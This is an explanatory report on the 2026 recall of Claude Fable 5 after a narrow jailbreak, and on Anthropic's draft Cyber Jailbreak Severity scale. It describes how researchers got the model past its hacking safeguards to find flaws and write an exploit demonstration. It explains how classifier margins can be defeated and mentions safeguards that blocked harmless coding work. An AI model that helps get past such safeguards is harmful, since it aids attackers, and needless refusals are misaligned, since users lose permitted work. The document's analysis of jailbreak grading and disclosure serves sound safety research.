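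Anthropic's espionage report contained no server addresses, malware samples or other technical traces that independent investigators could have used to look for the same group. It also did not explain why Chinese state hackers would run a secret operation through an American company whose staff could examine their requests. They may have wanted the best available model and considered the accounts disposable, but this is a guess. Publishing all the details could identify victims and teach other attackers, which is a good reason to withhold the prompts but a weaker reason to withhold server addresses.

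The September 2026 report is easier to check because it lists technical traces for several cases. It also refers to a July Microsoft report that described GTG-20006's method of attacking hotel guests through the Wi-Fi. The Microsoft report supports the existence of the campaign but does not confirm how much of the work Claude did, which only Anthropic can measure.

Anthropic acknowledges that the cases in the report "aren't typical misuse", and few of the 832 accounts used Claude to move through a network, which supports that. Even rare cases can do enormous damage, as the airline and identity records show. But the 34-hour theft does not show what an average criminal with a working jailbreak can do.

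Chatbots' invented results limit attackers, and in 2025 Anthropic called them an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They are less of an obstacle when results are easy to check. A program can test stolen passwords and discard the ones that fail without human help, but it is harder to detect automatically when a chatbot has misjudged which of a ministry's documents are important.

After the developers of PHP, a programming language used on many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. According to Otto, most did not work and were probably written by AI. Yet Google had counted 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in August, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of 8 per month in 2025. Google's count does not separate flaws found by AI from those found by people, or show how many of the attackers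 had used a jailbreak.

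## The recall of Claude Fable 5 and the rating of jailbreaks

In June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models after learning of a jailbreak, although nobody had publicly linked the jailbreak to a crime. The dispute that followed was mostly about how serious it was. The two sides had no agreed way to measure severity, and Anthropic has since proposed one.

### From release to recall

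On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong restrictions on hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and was available only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A complete jailbreak of Fable 5 would have given any customer much the same abilities.

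Before the release, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private companies and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still expected some jailbreaks to succeed, so it kept customers' data for 30 days to study those jailbreaks.

Pliny, who had jailbroken GPT-4o within hours of its launch in 2024, soon claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. The claim is disputed. Anthropic said on 12 June that every potential jailbreak disclosed to it had produced either harmless answers or minor findings, which is consistent with a narrow jailbreak but not a serious one. Such claims are hard to judge because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anyone checking one has to establish which model wrote the answer, and then whether it contained anything that other tools would not have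 given.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June Anthropic received an export-control directive. The directive required it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order (3)* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

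Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, although the directive did not require it to cut off Americans. It did so because the directive took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

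### How serious was the finding?

The Commerce Department's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic said the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It did not think this justified recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop the release of new models.

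Anthropic added on 30 June that, in its tests, other models including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If these tests were fair, an attacker gained almost nothing by jailbreaking Fable 5 in this way.

Anthropic did not explain how it had prompted the weaker models. The prompts could affect the result, because finding a flaw in a large program is much harder than recognising it in a file that someone has already picked out. Neither Amazon's report nor the government's evidence is public, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

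Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and helped make coordinated disclosure normal practice, rejected the word "jailbreak" because, in her view, the researchers had made a defensive request. A programmer who asks for flaws to be found and fixed is doing routine security work, and may also need a demonstration of an exploit to prove that a flaw is real or to test a repair.

Whether she is right depends on whether a jailbreak is defined by the request or by the safeguard. The researchers got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards were set to block, which is a jailbreak in the sense used here. But Anthropic says it deliberately set those safeguards to block some harmless work. By the company's account, the researchers got past a restriction without getting anything dangerous.

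The exploit demonstration fits this account less well. Anthropic's June 12 statement did not mention it. In July, the company published a list of what Fable 5's safeguards should block and included writing exploits among the high-risk activities. So one of the results Amazon reported seems to be something Anthropic considers high-risk, even if much weaker models could produce the same code.

The government had some reason for caution. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and a narrow jailbreak can be an early sign of a broader one. If officials feared that a foreign intelligence service would find it, waiting two weeks for test results might have seemed reckless. But the Commerce Department did not publicly make this case for the order. By Anthropic's account, the department's testing centre, CAISI, later examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

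### Legal questions about the directive

Digital Applied (2026), a marketing company's blog, identifies the directive as an "is informed" letter under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department can use such a letter to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without first issuing a rule for the whole industry. The blog cites a section of the Act that concerns emerging technologies. The blog is a weak source on a legal question, but its account is consistent with the speed of the order and its application only to Anthropic.

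American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even when both people are in the United States. This explains how the order could reach Anthropic's own employees. Whether using a chatbot counts as receiving the technology is less clear. Fable 5's customers get answers, while the model's files stay on the company's computers, and one could argue that only those files are the controlled technology. The government could reply that a customer who can make the model find flaws gets the benefit of the technology without the files.

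The directive also created a practical problem for other companies. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI developers to consider whether they need ways to evaluate their users' nationality. A company that collects this information could comply with a similar order without cutting off its American customers, but it would have to ask for identity documents from many people who only want help with routine tasks, such as writing an email.

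Anthropic objected to the process as well as the decision. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law that sets out a transparent procedure based on technical facts. Ten days before the directive, an executive order had called for a voluntary arrangement giving officials early access to leading models, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) called the result a licensing system in practice. Lutnick's use of "approve" is consistent with that description.

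### The repair and the safety margin

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that in the few remaining cases the answer may lack the detail an attacker would need. It gives no figure for reworded versions of the technique, and rewording has defeated other companies' fixes.

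The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. This is odd because Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws, so a programmer or an attacker may still get the answer. If the answer was never dangerous, passing the request on makes sense, but then the repair did more to satisfy the government than to protect anyone.

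The dispute over the finding concerns what Anthropic calls a safety margin. A classifier can't separate harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, so the company sets it to block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger margin than any earlier model.

An invented example shows how the margin works. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for danger, and anything scoring 70 or more really is dangerous. A jailbreak then disguises the requests, which lowers each score by 25 points. The last two columns show what happens to the disguised requests under two settings.

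| Request | Score when asked plainly | Score with the jailbreak | Classifier blocks at 70 | Classifier blocks at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debug ordinary code | 25 | 0 | Answered | Answered |
| Find a simple flaw | 50 | 25 | Answered | Answered |
| Build a chain of exploits | 90 | 65 | Answered | Blocked |

With the classifier set at 70, the jailbreak gets the attacker a chain of exploits. With it set at 30, the same jailbreak gets only the simple flaw, which the classifier would otherwise have blocked as part of its safety margin. A better disguise that lowered the score by more than 60 points would defeat the classifier at either setting.

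The stricter setting burdens people who never try to jailbreak anything. A programmer who openly asks the model to find a simple flaw gets a refusal. Anthropic acknowledged that many users had complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad.

Anthropic says the Amazon finding and every other jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June fall within this margin. In July, it described how the classifiers were meant to handle four kinds of request, to make that claim easier to check.

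| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding malware from security software | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, breaking into a network during a security test, finding flaws that other available models can't easily find | Block until the company can better confirm who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many, block a large fraction |
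| Benign use | Debugging, installing updates, studying how existing malware works | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Finding software flaws appears in two of these categories. Whether it is high-risk depends on what other models can do, so a request that is high-risk in June may be low-risk by December if competitors have caught up.

### Four scores for one jailbreak

In the same July publication, Anthropic set out an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had been developing with its Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 for a jailbreak that poses no real risk to CJS-4 for a critical one. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

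A jailbreak gets a score on each of four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only a single flaw scores 0.
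- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack. A jailbreak that succeeds on the first try scores higher than one that needs many attempts.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

Capability gain and ease of weaponization involve different kinds of skill. A jailbreak that produces code good enough to impress a professional hacker but takes weeks of clever prompting to repeat would score high for capability gain and low for ease. Unreliable output reduces the capability gain, because an attacker who has to pick the one working exploit out of twenty still needs the expertise the model was supposed to supply.

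The four scores are added together, and the total determines the level. Anthropic describes the scale as "logarithmic in spirit", which gives adding some justification. If the risk from a jailbreak is roughly a product of four factors, its logarithm is a sum:

log(gain × breadth × ease × discoverability) = log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(discoverability)

The comparison fails when capability gain is zero, because a product would then be zero however easy the jailbreak is to find and use, while a sum would still count the other three scores. Anthropic handles this case with a special rule that stops the scoring and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

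Adding also assumes that one point means about the same on every criterion. Two invented jailbreaks show why this matters.

| Jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps experts, known to one researcher | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Helps beginners slightly, posted online | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

They get the same total, though many people would worry much more about the first. Anthropic has not shown that a point of discoverability adds as much risk as a point of capability gain, and doing so would be hard without data on real attacks.

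A second rule partly corrects for such cases. The calculated level is a minimum, so a developer may raise it but never lower it. Anthropic says a developer might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, if there is no quick repair, or if the jailbreak is much more dangerous in combination with another one.

This rule makes it harder for a company to explain away an embarrassing score. The company can still choose low scores on the four criteria, and the choice between 0 and 1 for capability gain matters most. If Anthropic was right that every model it tested could match Fable 5's output, the Amazon finding would probably score 0 for capability gain and be rated CJS-0. If the government had shown even a small gain, the other three scores would have counted too.

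### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own commands on other people's computers. The flaw was in Log4j, a component that a vast number of programs used to record their activity.

In two of Anthropic's hypothetical cases, someone jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and gets it to discover Log4Shell. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw at that time. The attacker therefore has a way into a huge number of systems that nobody knows to protect, and the jailbreak gets a more severe rating.

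In the third case, someone jailbreaks a model today and gets it to find the same flaw. Log4Shell is now famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is 0 and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model does the same thing in all three cases, and only the available alternatives change.

This doesn't conflict with the rule against lowering a score. The rule stops a developer from going below the level it has calculated, but the developer can use a new baseline if it recalculates later.

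The example also shows why developers need the option to raise a level on the scale. A technique that found only Log4Shell would score 0 for breadth because it worked on a single flaw. Yet attackers could have done enormous damage with that flaw alone in 2021. It fits Anthropic's description of a novel critical flaw in widely used software, so a developer could raise the level.

The baseline is rarely as clear as it is for Log4Shell. For the Amazon finding, Anthropic had to test what other models could do. A government that has to decide within a day may not have such results, or may not trust them if they come from the company it is investigating.

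### Who can obtain the technique

Of the criteria, discoverability comes closest to measuring who can get hold of a jailbreak. A technique gets the full score if it is already public or so easy to find that it is effectively public, and 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted person is keeping it confidential.

The DAN prompts of 2023 would have received the full score for discoverability, since anyone could copy them from Reddit. A prompt that a researcher reports privately would score 0 while it stays private. If the researcher posts it, the score rises to the maximum within minutes, even though neither the model nor the prompt has changed. A developer that delays a repair because of a low score is therefore relying on the people who know about the jailbreak not to publish it.

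The Amazon finding is hard to score for ease of discovery. It came from researchers at a company that works with Anthropic, which suggests a low score. But if the technique was little more than asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix it, many programmers could have found it by accident during ordinary work, which suggests a high score.

Paid services also make jailbreaks hard to rate. The draft describes only how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A seller who hides a jailbreak behind a chat page keeps the technique secret, so it might seem hard to obtain even though customers can use it. To reflect the risk, a score would have to count access to the jailbreak's effects as well as knowledge of its text.

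### Who does the grading

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object that AI companies grade jailbreaks of their own products, often using criteria they keep private. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to understate a jailbreak's severity. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading companies. In his experience, companies listen to its findings but dispute how serious they are and set their own timetable for fixes.

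Barton-Cooper and Gleave still support Anthropic's scale, because a published standard at least lets outsiders see how a company reached its rating. They want companies to let an independent expert hear appeals. If a company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics. For the longer term, they propose an independent organisation that would receive jailbreaks, grade them, and tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. They base this proposal on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for conventional software since 1988.

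The Fable 5 case supports their argument. Anthropic judged the finding harmless, the Commerce Department evidently did not, and nobody independent of both could publicly settle the disagreement. An outside grader might have reassured the government sooner or shown that Anthropic was wrong.

Anthropic opened a new channel where anyone can report hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. For jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it still requires researchers to join a programme and sign an agreement that bars them from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure,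 since the recall concerned hacking.

Three other companies, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

### A baseline that other companies set

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) had warned in February that capabilities considered advanced today may later become commonplace in defence. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Measuring a single jailbreak against a moving baseline is sensible, because blocking what everyone can already do protects nobody.

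Across the industry, though, it can have a perverse effect. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a test of what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks, but Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300.

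Anthropic's draft measures capability gain against the tools attackers already have. If these include a rival's model that anyone can jailbreak for $300, a jailbreak of Fable 5 scores lower because the rival's safeguards are weak. As more companies release capable models with poor safeguards, every company's jailbreaks will get lower scores, even though attackers as a group can do more harm. The scale measures only how much one jailbreak adds, so it can't show whether the total risk is acceptable.

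A good result in one test is also provisional. In an article published five days after FAR.AI's results, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that resisted the jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test, to help with cyberattacks.

There is little sign so far that criminals broke through Fable 5's safeguards. Only one misuse case in Anthropic's September report involved a Fable or Mythos model, and it concerned illicit distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. But Fable 5 was available for only part of the period the report covers.

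### Beyond hacking, and later proposals

The draft scale covers only cybersecurity, so it has no score for a jailbreak that produces nude images of a real person or instructions for a biological weapon. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers also do not cover fraud unless it involves malware or another form of hacking.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to extend the scale to other catastrophic risks. The four criteria would transfer fairly easily, but the evidence needed to apply them would be harder to get. Anthropic could run a weaker model to see whether it found the same software flaw. Nobody can safely test whether a weaker model's instructions for a dangerous virus work, so experts would have to estimate the capability gain. The baseline would probably also change differently, because a software company can make an exploit useless by repairing the flaw within days, but there is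 no comparable fix for people's vulnerability to a virus.

0din's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, which predates Anthropic's draft, describes a scale that counts how many models and companies a jailbreak affects. Anthropic's breadth score counts tasks and targets instead. Inception, the 2025 jailbreak that worked on eight companies' chatbots, would score well on 0din's scale, but the number of companies affected would not raise its breadth score under Anthropic's draft. That number matters to a government or a body like the CERT centre because it determines who needs a warning.

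Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal with three systems that security staff already use for software flaws. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it in the next 30 days, and SSVC uses a series of questions to reach a decision, such as whether to repair it immediately. Anthropic's scale combines severity with some of the factors that make an attack likely. It doesn't estimate whether anyone will attack, and it only partly covers how to respond. Anthropic promises to start countermeasures at once for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid, but the draft sets no level at which a government should restrict a model.

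In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*), which closely resemble three of Anthropic's criteria. The Forum's involvement makes it more likely that several companies will use the same scale, but the complaint about self-grading still applies because the Forum's members sell the models they would be rating.

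Officials may be using different criteria. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating leading AI models but was not making it public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a narrow jailbreak like Amazon's would lead to another recall.
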